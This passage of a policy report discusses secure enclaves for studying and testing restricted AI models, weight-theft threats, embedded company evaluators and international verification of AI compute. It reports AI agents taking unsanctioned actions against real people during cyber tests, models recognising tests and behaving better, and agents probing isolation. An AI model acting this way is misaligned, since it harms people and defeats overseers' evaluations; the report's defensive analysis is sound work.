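The second kind is testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. This needs about as much computing as the first kind, but the test questions and some of the answers are secret too. If the questions became public, they would probably end up in the training data of later models, and a correct answer about a pathogen could help a terrorist. The enclave also has to confine the model, because a cyber test may give an AI agent hacking tools and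 tell it to use them.

The third kind is training a new frontier model, which uses tens of thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. The training data, the code, the company's methods and the finished weights all have to stay secret, even though many engineers work with them every day.

| | Studying unreleased weights | Testing dangerous abilities | Training a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing** | One server to a few hundred GPUs | One server to a few hundred GPUs | Tens of thousands of GPUs or more |
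| **Secrets** | Weights and the model's design | Weights, questions and some answers | Weights, data, code and methods |
| **Isolation** | Users can't copy the weights | The model can't reach the outside world either | The whole cluster and everyone who works on it |
| **What existing enclaves offer** | Enough computing, but not enough protection from states | Enough computing and no internet, but designs meant for human users | Too little of everything |

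### RAND's five security levels

A company that lent its weights to a public enclave would have to consider who might steal them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, sorted attackers into five classes in *Securing AI Model Weights*. It then defined five security levels, each strong enough to withstand one class:

| Level | Attacker it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
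| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state's hackers |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations. Eight are probably beyond the three least capable classes of attacker but feasible for states. The experts disagreed much more about states' capabilities than about criminals', so the requirements for the top two security levels are less certain.

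RAND considered the security rules for critical infrastructure, which the US government says includes healthcare, but it did not grade any health-data enclave. US intelligence agencies believe that several foreign states can penetrate and disrupt this infrastructure. RAND concludes that the security requirements for these sectors, and the funding to meet them, don't reliably keep foreign states out.

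A comparison with a draft standard for SL5 gives a clearer idea of the gap. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They started from the same NIST catalogue as SP 800-171, but the result is very different from Oak Ridge's CITADEL:

| | CITADEL | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|
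| **Network** | Users log in remotely from approved internet addresses | No connection to any outside network |
| **Software** | Researchers bring their own code | Only tested and signed code runs near the weights |
| **People** | Project review and individual accounts | Interviews with staff and their referees, close monitoring, and two people present in sensitive areas |
| **Building** | Disks in locked cabinets | Construction based on rules for US intelligence facilities, with shielding against stray radio signals |
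| **Computers** | Nodes return to ordinary users between jobs | Separate machines for the weights |

A good health-data enclave probably meets SL2 and some of SL3. It should stop an opportunist, and its logging and output checks make theft by an insider harder. But a foreign intelligence service could recruit a researcher, attack a university computer with an approved network address, or tamper with equipment before it reached the laboratory. Controls for medical records were not designed to stop all of these attacks at once.

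Weights are easier to protect than medical records in one respect, because a limit on the speed of outgoing data can delay their theft for days. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit of this kind around the machines that hold the weights, as a last defence.

However, their standard would slow outside research. Anyone who wanted to look inside the model would have to work in the most protected zone, where every program must be tested and signed before it can run. Our researcher might change her program many times in an afternoon, and each change would need new approval.

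### How much protection frontier weights need

Recent proposals aim for SL5 eventually, and only for some models. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose members include Thiergart and colleagues, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It worries most about a company close to automating AI research, because a state that stole one of its models could use it to build better ones. The group wants companies to prepare the buildings and hardware now, so that they could switch on the full protections within six months of deciding to. It cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, a date that leaves little or no margin in the timetable.

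*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies cannot reach SL5 alone. Each extra layer of security costs more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the country, so a company has too little reason to pay for it. It also argues that SL5 needs isolated facilities at secure locations and powers that only a government has. The American think tank IFP has published a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, written by people who worked on RAND's security levels.

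Most of these writers promote SL5 professionally, and the standard is a first draft. Their case is still strong for a model that could speed up AI research or help build weapons, since nobody can recall stolen weights. It is much weaker if a rival has already released the weights of an equally capable model. A public enclave with SL3 protections could reasonably host a company's older model for outside study, even if hosting the company's newest one would be reckless.

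Companies have good reason to fear leaks even from a well-run enclave. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal model weights includes targeting extra, less secure copies, and lending weights to an enclave creates such a copy. The enclave's administrators and users also become possible insider threats, a risk on which RAND's experts largely agreed.

The companies' own security isn't perfect, though. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, said that some developers still kept model weights on researchers' laptops, but predicted that companies would increasingly confine them to data centres. A government site with few users could be safer, and at least one company has been willing to use such a site.

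### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3, then one of its most capable models, was running on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 chips that each combine a processor and a GPU. The laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network earlier that year. Scientists at all three American nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine for work such as studying how plutonium ages and making sure that safeguards against biological threats work. OpenAI worked with Microsoft to install the model under an agreement described in OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*.

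Venado shows that a company will put secret weights on a government supercomputer if the security is strong enough. But OpenAI was already selling access to o3, so the laboratory was not hosting an unreleased model. Its scientists also mainly use the model as a research tool, whereas our university researcher wants to study a model's internals. She and each of her students would need a security clearance to use the classified network.

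Venado is therefore a better precedent for government tests of dangerous abilities than for open academic research. Scientists there can already discuss classified details of weapons, which testers at a university cannot do. A company with an unreleased model would want to know how the laboratory keeps its own administrators from copying the weights, but the laboratory's announcement gives no details.

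### Testing a model without seeing it

Hardware enclaves offer a way to test weights without trusting the other side's administrators. In 2024 OpenMined ran a pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Each organisation prepared a fake version of what it wanted to protect, with the same format as the real one.
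2. A researcher used the fakes to write and try out a test.
3. Both organisations reviewed the code and the rules for using it, then signed their approval.
4. The model and the test questions travelled over encrypted connections to a hardware enclave on Microsoft's cloud, built around an NVIDIA H100 GPU.
5. The test ran, the researcher received the results, and the hardware enclave shut down and erased what was left.

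The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what to run. A real test with lawyers and security staff would presumably take much longer.

The pilot protected no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The researcher could also see the model's full design, which a company would not normally allow. Trask and colleagues warn that in a larger test spread over many GPUs, the timing of messages between the GPUs could reveal information.

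In 2026, OpenMined and its partners tested a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with unpublished questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the model's responses. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) present this mainly as a way to stop models from "peeking" at a test beforehand.

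This is an advance on the 2024 pilot, but the weights stayed on Google's own cloud, so it doesn't show that a company would send them to a public machine. Flash-Lite is also one of Google's smaller models, and querying a model requires less access than studying its internal activity. The same arrangement could in principle run code that records that activity and releases only a summary. Both sides would have to agree on how much the summary could reveal about the model's design.

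NAIRR researchers may be able to build on existing work on private testing of AI systems. OpenMined lists such testing among the uses it offers as a NAIRR partner, and NIST is working with OpenMined on tests that protect both the developer's model and the tester's data. Researchers still need a public host with suitable GPUs and a company willing to send it a model.

### Keeping the model in

A hardware enclave keeps people from seeing a model, but it doesn't stop an AI agent from using any network connection its testers give it. Britain's AI Security Institute found this problem during cyber tests between 25 and 28 July 2026, when agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

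The AI Security Institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that in some runs the agents "took sustained action against real people". The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered the design of the tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work.

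The AI Security Institute describes its incident as one of several across the sector in which, during tests, agents acted in ways their operators had not intended. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

These incidents are a strong argument for isolated test sites. CITADEL already keeps protected jobs off the internet, and its method of wiping each node after a job would also be useful between tests. But a cyber agent needs targets to attack, so an isolated site would have to provide its own imitation companies, websites and email accounts. These would have to stay convincing, because a model that detects they are fake may behave better than it would outside, making the results unreliable.

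An ordinary health-data enclave would also be a poor place for such an agent. Its designers planned for users who make mistakes or try to take out a file, not for a program that might probe the isolation for flaws at any hour. Thiergart and colleagues list misaligned models as an insider threat, but their first draft includes no measures specifically against them. On a shared supercomputer, an agent that escaped could expose other projects' patient records. Cyber tests would be safer on separate hardware, which is affordable because the tests don't need a whole supercomputer.

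A secure test site still needs access to the models it is meant to test. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute cannot compel companies to share theirs. In September 2026 Anthropic, which had worked with the institute before, declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). A public enclave would also depend on companies' goodwill unless a law required them to use it.

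### Training on public machines

Public machines are large enough for the first two kinds of work, but they may not be large enough for training. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a useful minimum for comparison.

Venado's chips can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If a training program achieved 40% of that speed, all 2,560 chips together would need 10²⁶ ÷ (2,560 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 98 million seconds, or just over three years, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

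| Machine | Peak operations per second (16-bit) | Time for 10²⁶ operations at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Venado, 2,560 chips | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.1 years |
| Frontier, 9,856 nodes | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 6.4 months |
| A cluster of 100,000 chips like Venado's | 10²⁰ | 29 days |

The estimate for Frontier is generous, because its chips are older and a training program might well achieve less than 40%. It also assumes that Oak Ridge would turn away every other scientist for half a year. The leading companies have clusters of at least 100,000 chips, and training their newest models almost certainly takes more than 10²⁶ operations.

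The government may narrow the gap. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced plans for Solstice, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 newer NVIDIA chips. But to meet the draft SL5 standard, a laboratory would also have to isolate the entire cluster and screen its staff. It could not easily spread the work over several smaller public machines, because the draft keeps each protected zone in one building and requires large transfers between zones to be moved on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that these rules may make training across several sites impossible.

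The Department of Energy also has orders to build a more secure platform. A November 2025 executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and directed the department to create an American Science and Security Platform that combines its supercomputers with secure cloud computing, scientific datasets and AI models. The platform must meet federal cybersecurity standards, and rules for classified work where they apply. The order called for a first demonstration on at least one scientific problem within 270 days, or by late August 2026.

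The platform could provide much of what an enclave for restricted models needs, including vetted users and separate levels of security. But the order focuses on using AI in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. It doesn't direct the department to host a company's unreleased weights so that outsiders can look for faults in them.

The government's AI Action Plan has a similar gap. It calls for secure computing at NSF and the Department of Energy, but the purpose is access to restricted government data, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The plan also recommends technical standards for high-security data centres that could protect the government's own AI work from foreign states, and it favours research on how AI systems work and how to control them. It doesn't combine these aims, though a secure site for frontier models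 would serve all of them.

The shortage of computing matters less for safety research because researchers rarely need to train a frontier model. They can learn a good deal by training deliberate faults into small models, or by studying a large model that someone else has trained. Public money would go much further on a few hundred well-protected GPUs for this work than on trying to match the computing power of frontier AI companies.

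### NAIRR's rule on public results

A researcher who found a willing company would still have to meet the NAIRR pilot's terms, under which "all project results must be open and publishable", according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. Teams are expected to publish their findings and make everything they produce publicly available "to the extent possible". They must also send short updates after one month and six months, and a three-page report at the end.

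This is a reasonable condition for free public computing, and it causes little trouble for most medical research. A geneticist can publish her findings about tumours without publishing anyone's genome. Similarly, our researcher could publish her finding that a model recognises tests, and the method she used, while the secret weights stayed in the enclave. AI safety is one of NAIRR's focus areas, so the subject itself is no obstacle.

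Tests for dangerous abilities fit the rule less well. If a model explained how to make a virus more infectious, the tester could publish a score but not the answer, so other scientists would have to trust the score without seeing the evidence. A new frontier model trained in secret would break the rule unless its developer released it afterwards, since the model is the project's main product.

The words "to the extent possible" leave some room, but a company is unlikely to risk its weights by relying on such a vague phrase. NSF could resolve this with a separate agreement for restricted models. The agreement could require publication of the question, the method and the main conclusion, and let the company object only to listed categories of secret, within a fixed time. The action plan gives NSF some reason to try, because it calls for NAIRR to work with leading companies to widen researchers'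 access to private models, according to the text reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025).

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies may prefer to have outsiders study a model inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models. Six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says this arrangement lets it show evaluators material it will not publish, such as details of its computing and training, and let them report their own conclusions.

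OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure environment on the company's premises, a procedure for disputes and rules on publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine training and OpenAI's own use of its models, as well as tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job, a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

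Evaluators working inside a company have large advantages over those using a public enclave. The weights don't have to leave the company, and the evaluators can use its computers and question the people who built the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, when the company is already using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and evaluators inside the company can examine these procedures in a way they couldn't with only a copy of the model at Oak Ridge.

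Apollo's role at OpenAI depends on offering this kind of evaluation, so it is not neutral. But its argument is sound when the question is whether a company is handling a model safely. A public enclave is better suited to questions about the model itself, especially ones that take years to answer or that the company has no interest in asking.

The first results from Anthropic also show a drawback of company-run access. METR published its conclusions on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers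 know that something is missing but can't check the reasoning.

In enclave terms, Anthropic controlled entry, owned the machines and checked the outputs of a study about itself. A public enclave could have given the output check to staff who don't work for the company. They might have blocked some of the same material, since trade secrets would still have needed protection. But they would have had no reason to remove a finding because it was embarrassing, and readers could have been more confident that nobody had.

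The company also decides how much the evaluators may see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Both companies started these programmes voluntarily and could presumably narrow or end them.

The programmes also take only a few established organisations at a time, and our university researcher has no obvious way to join one. She would probably learn more from a year studying a slightly older model in a public enclave than from the newest model if she can only query it from outside.

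## Putting an enclave under international oversight

A public enclave could take a safety study out of a company's control, but the country that owned the machine would still control the study, which other governments might not accept. If American researchers reported that a new model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, Chinese officials might doubt the result or suspect that the same computers were also training a military model. Under international oversight, outsiders could check what the enclave was doing without taking its secrets.

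No government appears to have proposed international oversight for NAIRR Secure, so its design remains an open question. The best guides are nuclear inspections, which have faced a similar problem for decades, and recent research on verifying AI agreements. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make such agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. A longer study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious about timing. It finds that states could already verify a project that pools their resources, but not yet rules on what a data centre computes. They could probably verify those rules after five years of serious work.

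### Managed access

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, its teams helped uncover a large secret weapons programme in Iraq that yearly inspections of declared sites had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). In 1997 the agency's members adopted the Model Additional Protocol, a template for voluntary agreements that give inspectors more information and wider access. By October 2017, 148 countries had signed such an agreement.

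Wider access brings inspectors closer to secrets, so the protocol includes managed access, which lets a country ask for limits on an inspection to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a weapon. Under the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), these limits must not prevent inspectors from giving "credible assurance" that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

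An enclave could copy this rule, but not the protocol's notice periods. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. Those periods work for plutonium, which leaves traces that are hard to clean up. A supercomputer can erase the evidence of a job in minutes, and CITADEL wipes its nodes after every job. The evidence therefore has to be recorded while the job is running, in a form the host cannot change later.

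Managed access also depends on how much the host excludes from the agreement. When the United States accepted the protocol, it excluded anything that would give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance", as quoted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A country hosting an AI enclave could claim that almost any frontier model has such significance. An agreement would need to list in advance which machines and projects it covered, or the host could exempt a project once an inspector showed interest in it.

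### Information barriers

Inspectors sometimes need to measure an object that is secret. In the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to verify plutonium from nuclear weapons without revealing how the weapons were made. *The Trilateral Initiative*, by Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes the solution the three parties chose.

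The solution was an information barrier. Instruments measure a sealed container in full, but they are closed off so that nobody can read the measurements. The system compares the measurements with agreed limits and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail on three questions:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is there at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as in weapons?
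- Is the mass above an agreed minimum?

The inspectors learn that the container holds a significant amount of weapons-grade plutonium, but not the exact amount or composition.

The three parties held 98 joint events, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), and their working group found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. By late 2001 they had almost agreed on a model contract. Scientists continued the work after the initiative closed, and in 2009 they demonstrated a prototype that satisfied American and Russian security forces, according to *Verification Is Possible*.

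But the IAEA never used the system on either country's weapons plutonium. New governments in Washington and Moscow lost interest, declared the initiative a success in 2002 and ended it. Neither negotiated an agreement to carry it out, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014). A technical problem also remained, because the IAEA could not be sure that an instrument built by Russia didn't always show a pass, and Russia could not be sure that one built by the IAEA wasn't recording secrets.

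With the barrier, inspectors would have learned only that the contents of the containers had the three agreed properties. The parties decided not to try to establish that the containers held real warheads or parts of them, because that would have put more secrets at risk.

An information barrier for AI would be more flexible than a nuclear one, because a computer can run almost any test on hidden data and release only the result. Choosing the test would be much harder. Physicists know which few properties make plutonium suitable for a weapon, but nobody has a similar list of what makes a model dangerous. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that even perfect proof that a model scored below some limit would not show that the limit addressed the danger.

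### Four ways to share control

States could oversee an enclave in at least four ways. They differ mainly in who holds the encryption keys, who can stop a job and what the host would keep if it broke the agreement.

| Arrangement | Who holds the keys | Who can stop a job | If the host defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visiting inspectors** | The host | The host. Inspectors can only report | Inspectors lose access, and the host keeps everything |
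| **Records sent abroad** | The host. Partners hold fingerprints of its logs | The host | Partners notice when the records stop, but the host keeps everything |
| **Joint control** | Several states, each with a share | The host, or enough partners to withhold approval | The host gets the building and the chips, but has trouble reading the files |
| **International facility** | The organisation or its members jointly | The facility's managers, under rules set by the members | The members may lose their machines to the host |

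### Visiting inspectors

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes what inspectors could do at a data centre. They could compare the chips' serial numbers with a declared inventory, read the activity logs, look for signs of tampering and examine the records of large training runs. They could also stay at the site permanently, or arrive at short notice in response to a suspected violation, as chemical weapons inspectors can.

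Physical inspection is the easiest arrangement to start with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as possible today, although it needs a lot of staff and can't monitor a site continuously. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that more physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. For example, an inspector who can walk around the machine room depends less on new kinds of chip.

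The weakness of inspections is that the host has weeks between visits to doctor logs, which Wasil and colleagues list as one way to cheat. The host can also end the visits. After the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, Iran began restricting inspectors' access to data and sites, according to Defense One (2026). The inspectors could report the restrictions but could not prevent them.

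### Records sent abroad

If an enclave sent evidence abroad as it was produced, the host would have much less time to alter it. The Additional Protocol provides a precedent, since it lets IAEA instruments send their readings out of the country with no inspector present.

The host could send a daily fingerprint of its logs instead of the logs themselves, which might reveal researchers' names and methods. That would be enough as long as the host had to produce the matching log if the inspectors later questioned a job.

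*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device for this purpose. It would sit where a computing cluster connects to the outside world and capture all the traffic for later checks. The design is only schematic so far. Each side would again worry about who had built the device, so Harack and colleagues suggest installing two or more independently designed devices that fingerprint the same traffic. If the fingerprints differed, everyone would know something was wrong. Only the host's device would keep a copy of the contents.

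That is a promising answer to the problem the Trilateral Initiative left unsolved, because neither side would have to trust the other's fingerprints. The host would still need to make sure the foreign device sent out nothing else, which should be easier with a simple device than with a leading AI chip. Harack and colleagues think rivals could even make the simple parts together in an older chip factory.

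A host could hide information in the last digits of ordinary-looking numbers, and inspectors with complete records of the traffic might still take it for noise. The partners also couldn't stop a job they objected to. If the host cut the connection, the partners would know at once that something had changed, but the host would still have the machine, the weights and the data.

### Joint control

Under joint control, no state can use the enclave alone. In one version, the gateway encrypts everything that leaves the enclave with one key from each side, so neither side can read a stolen copy without the other's key. In another, the chips run only while they have a valid licence, and several states have to approve each licence. The partners can stop a job by refusing to renew the licence.

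The states can share the key to the licensing system so that none of them ever holds all of it. A toy version shows how. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives each of three states one point on it:

- State A gets (1, 10).
- State B gets (2, 13).
- State C gets (3, 16).

Any two states can draw the line through their points and find that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A single state learns nothing about that number, because a line through one point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use the same principle with enormous numbers and a different kind of arithmetic.

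The number of states that must agree is a political choice. If all three must approve a licence, each has a veto, and destroying one share would stop the enclave from getting more licences. If two are enough, no state can run or block a job alone, but two can act together against the third.

A host that broke the agreement would get the building, its chips and the encrypted files. It might also copy some data from the memory of machines that were still running, so Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe the computers. The host might also remove the licence locks. A lock fitted around a rack of machines would probably be easy to defeat. A lock built into the chips would be much harder to defeat, but putting it into new chips and replacing the old ones would take years.

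The United States would be very unlikely to accept joint control of a machine like Frontier, because a foreign veto could interrupt thousands of other scientists' work. It makes more sense for a small, separate enclave to which both sides have contributed something secret. For example, one government might bring a model and the other its questions about biological weapons.

### An international facility

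People who want governments to share a site for advanced AI often point to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states pay for it together and govern it through a council, so no single country owns the results.

CERN is a good model for sharing costs and decisions, but a poor one for secrecy. It does no military work and publishes its results, so it has little to hide from its members. A laboratory for restricted AI models would have to hide weights and test questions from some of the countries that paid for it.

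Harack and colleagues propose a "neutral mutually verified data center", which is closer to what this would require. It would be in a third country or under an international body. Rival states would build it together, inspect every machine and monitor it continuously. Normally, nothing could enter or leave unless both sides agreed.

They see several advantages in doing large amounts of AI work there. Inspectors could test a model on neighbouring machines, so it would never have to leave the building. Inspectors would also have fewer sites to watch. A state that had moved many of its chips to the facility would lose them if it abandoned the agreement, which would give it a reason to stay.

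The host country could still send in soldiers. Spreading the work over facilities in several countries would reduce the damage if one did, and would make it harder for any host to extract concessions by threatening to shut its site. Cyberattacks are probably a greater obstacle. Harack and colleagues write that the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and that monitoring by rival states would make them harder to solve. Isolating a site would make it safer from hackers, but would also make it harder for foreign monitors to send out their readings.

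For NAIRR Secure, combining visiting inspectors with records sent abroad seems the most realistic choice. The United States would keep control of its machines, and its partners would get evidence that is hard to change afterwards.

### An inspection, step by step

Suppose an American enclave with 1,000 GPUs works under such an agreement. A team wants to fine-tune a company's restricted model on hospital records to find out how much the model memorises. The inspectors are not allowed to see the weights or the records. The agreement limits each training run to 10²³ operations and bans training on certain pathogen data.

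**The host declares the project.** The declaration gives the purpose, the dates and the amount of computing, which is 250 GPUs for ten days. It also includes fingerprints of the code, the hospital records and the model's starting weights. With the same assumptions about the GPUs as in the earlier estimate of training compute, the run would take:

250 × 864,000 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 8.6 × 10²² operations

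This is within the limit. During the run, the enclave saves a copy of the model every hour and sends that copy's fingerprint abroad, for a total of 240 fingerprints.

**The inspectors compare the declaration with the evidence.** Attestations show whether the GPUs ran the declared program. The inspectors also check that the enclave has accounted for all its computing time, which comes to 240,000 GPU-hours over the ten days:

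| Use | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| The declared project | 60,000 |
| Other declared projects | 165,000 |
| Idle | 15,000 |
| **Total** | **240,000** |

If the power meters show that GPUs reported as idle were drawing as much electricity as the busy ones, the host has to explain why.

Once the host has sent all its fingerprints, the inspectors pick 20 of the 240 hours at random to rerun. They use a small cluster at the same site that both sides have checked and guard together. For each chosen hour, the cluster loads the model saved at the start, repeats the training and compares the result with the model saved at the end. This takes 5,000 GPU-hours, or about two days on 100 GPUs of the same kind. The cluster does this inside hardware enclaves, so the inspectors don't see the model or the patients' records. Another program searches the training data for the banned material.

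The cluster releases only a pass or a fail for each check. The inspectors report to the partner governments whether the run stayed within the limit, used the declared code and avoided the banned data.

How much confidence this gives depends on the size of the sample. If the host had faked *m* of the 240 hours and the inspectors reran *s* of them, the chance of catching at least one fake would be roughly:

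1 − (1 − *m*/240)^*s*

The exact chance is slightly higher, because the inspectors never pick the same hour twice. If the host had faked 24 hours, rerunning 20 would give the inspectors about an 89% chance of finding at least one fake. If it had faked only two, the chance would be about 16%, and they would need to rerun 164 hours, more than two-thirds of the job, to raise it to 90%.

The Trilateral Initiative faced the same trade-off. Its working group assumed that losing about 1% of the monitored plutonium could matter strategically, and based its sampling plan on that figure. Two hours out of 240 is also about 1%, so applying that standard to a training run would be expensive. States could accept a lower standard for a memorisation study than for a model that might help design weapons.

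The reruns would not perfectly match the original results even if the host were honest, because the same program can give slightly different results on different GPUs. The inspectors would therefore have to allow small discrepancies, and a clever host might hide something within them. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool such reruns is an unsolved research problem.

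Their methods are also intended for work that uses thousands of chips for months, and smaller violations are harder to find. If the power meters in the example were accurate to 5%, the host could hide up to 12,000 GPU-hours from them, enough for 16 fine-tuning runs that each use ten GPUs for three days. Logs from the chips and the network might still reveal these runs.

A pass or a fail can leak information too. If the inspectors could write any test, they could test for whether a particular patient had HIV. The host therefore has to review the inspectors' code before it runs. But the inspectors may want to keep some of their tests secret so that the host can't prepare for them. One compromise is for the host to approve the program and the form of its answers, while the test questions stay encrypted.

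A broken sensor or a mislabelled file could cause a failed check, so a failure would not prove that the host had cheated. The Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to give a country the chance to explain a discrepancy before drawing conclusions, and an enclave needs the same rule.

### Laws against foreign inspectors

One objection is that many inspectors could not lawfully enter an enclave. NIH's ban on countries of concern, the Justice Department's data rule and export controls would keep many foreigners from accessing genomic data or restricted technology. The Department of Energy would also have to review foreign inspectors before they entered its laboratories.

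The U.S. Code also restricts IAEA inspectors. It bars citizens of countries that the U.S. government has designated as supporters of terrorism from carrying out inspections under the Additional Protocol, and it requires government staff to accompany all other inspectors at all times. It also forbids the IAEA to take environmental samples from specific American locations unless the president has told Congress that the sampling is necessary and would not expose anything of direct national security significance.

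These rules weaken inspections, but they show that inspections and strict security laws can coexist. Congress could write similar terms for an AI enclave. The host could also reject individual inspectors. Under the Additional Protocol, a country has three months to do so, and if it doesn't respond in that time, it accepts the inspector by default.

An inspector who sees only pass or fail results has much less access than a researcher who works with the data, which should make an exemption easier to justify. Government lawyers would still have to decide whether letting the inspector walk through the machine room, or sending the fingerprints abroad, counted as an export. Moving patient records or model weights to an international facility would be much harder to allow, which is another reason to rerun the sample inside the host country.

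### What inspectors might learn

Even with managed access, inspectors may learn secrets, such as the layout of a cluster or something they work out from a pattern of failed tests. Instruments can also reveal more than intended. Harack and colleagues note that someone who measured a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second could extract data from it, even with its confidential mode on. Measuring average power use over longer periods is much safer.

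Automatic checks limit what people see, but some questions need human judgement, and inspectors can't erase their memories as computers can. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors who had seen sensitive material might be banned from working for any government or leading AI company for several years. In an extreme case, they might have to live in isolation for a time, which would make recruitment difficult. The team considers isolation unworkable in most situations.

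Companies sometimes accept this kind of risk. Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine their source code in closely controlled rooms, and Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators work inside their companies. But those companies could choose their visitors. A rival power might send an inspector to learn as much as possible, so the host would have good reason to insist on automatic checks wherever they were good enough.

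The site also affects the risk. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment so that inspectors can visit without seeing that equipment. By that standard, Los Alamos would be a very poor site for foreign inspections. A university centre such as San Diego's would be easier to open to inspectors, but it would need much better security before it could hold a company's newest model weights.

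### A host that controls the building

The host controls physical access and the electricity supply, and it employs most of the staff, so it could add a hidden cable, replace a sensor or feed false data to the device that makes the fingerprints.

The usual reply is to measure the same activity in several independent ways. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips
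- devices that record traffic between chips
- sensors for things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering by other countries

A host that faked its scheduler logs would also have to fake matching network records and power readings and persuade its engineers to keep quiet, which would be much harder than editing one file. But Baker and colleagues concede that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make much more progress on them. Whistleblowing and interviews need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government willing to threaten its own employees.

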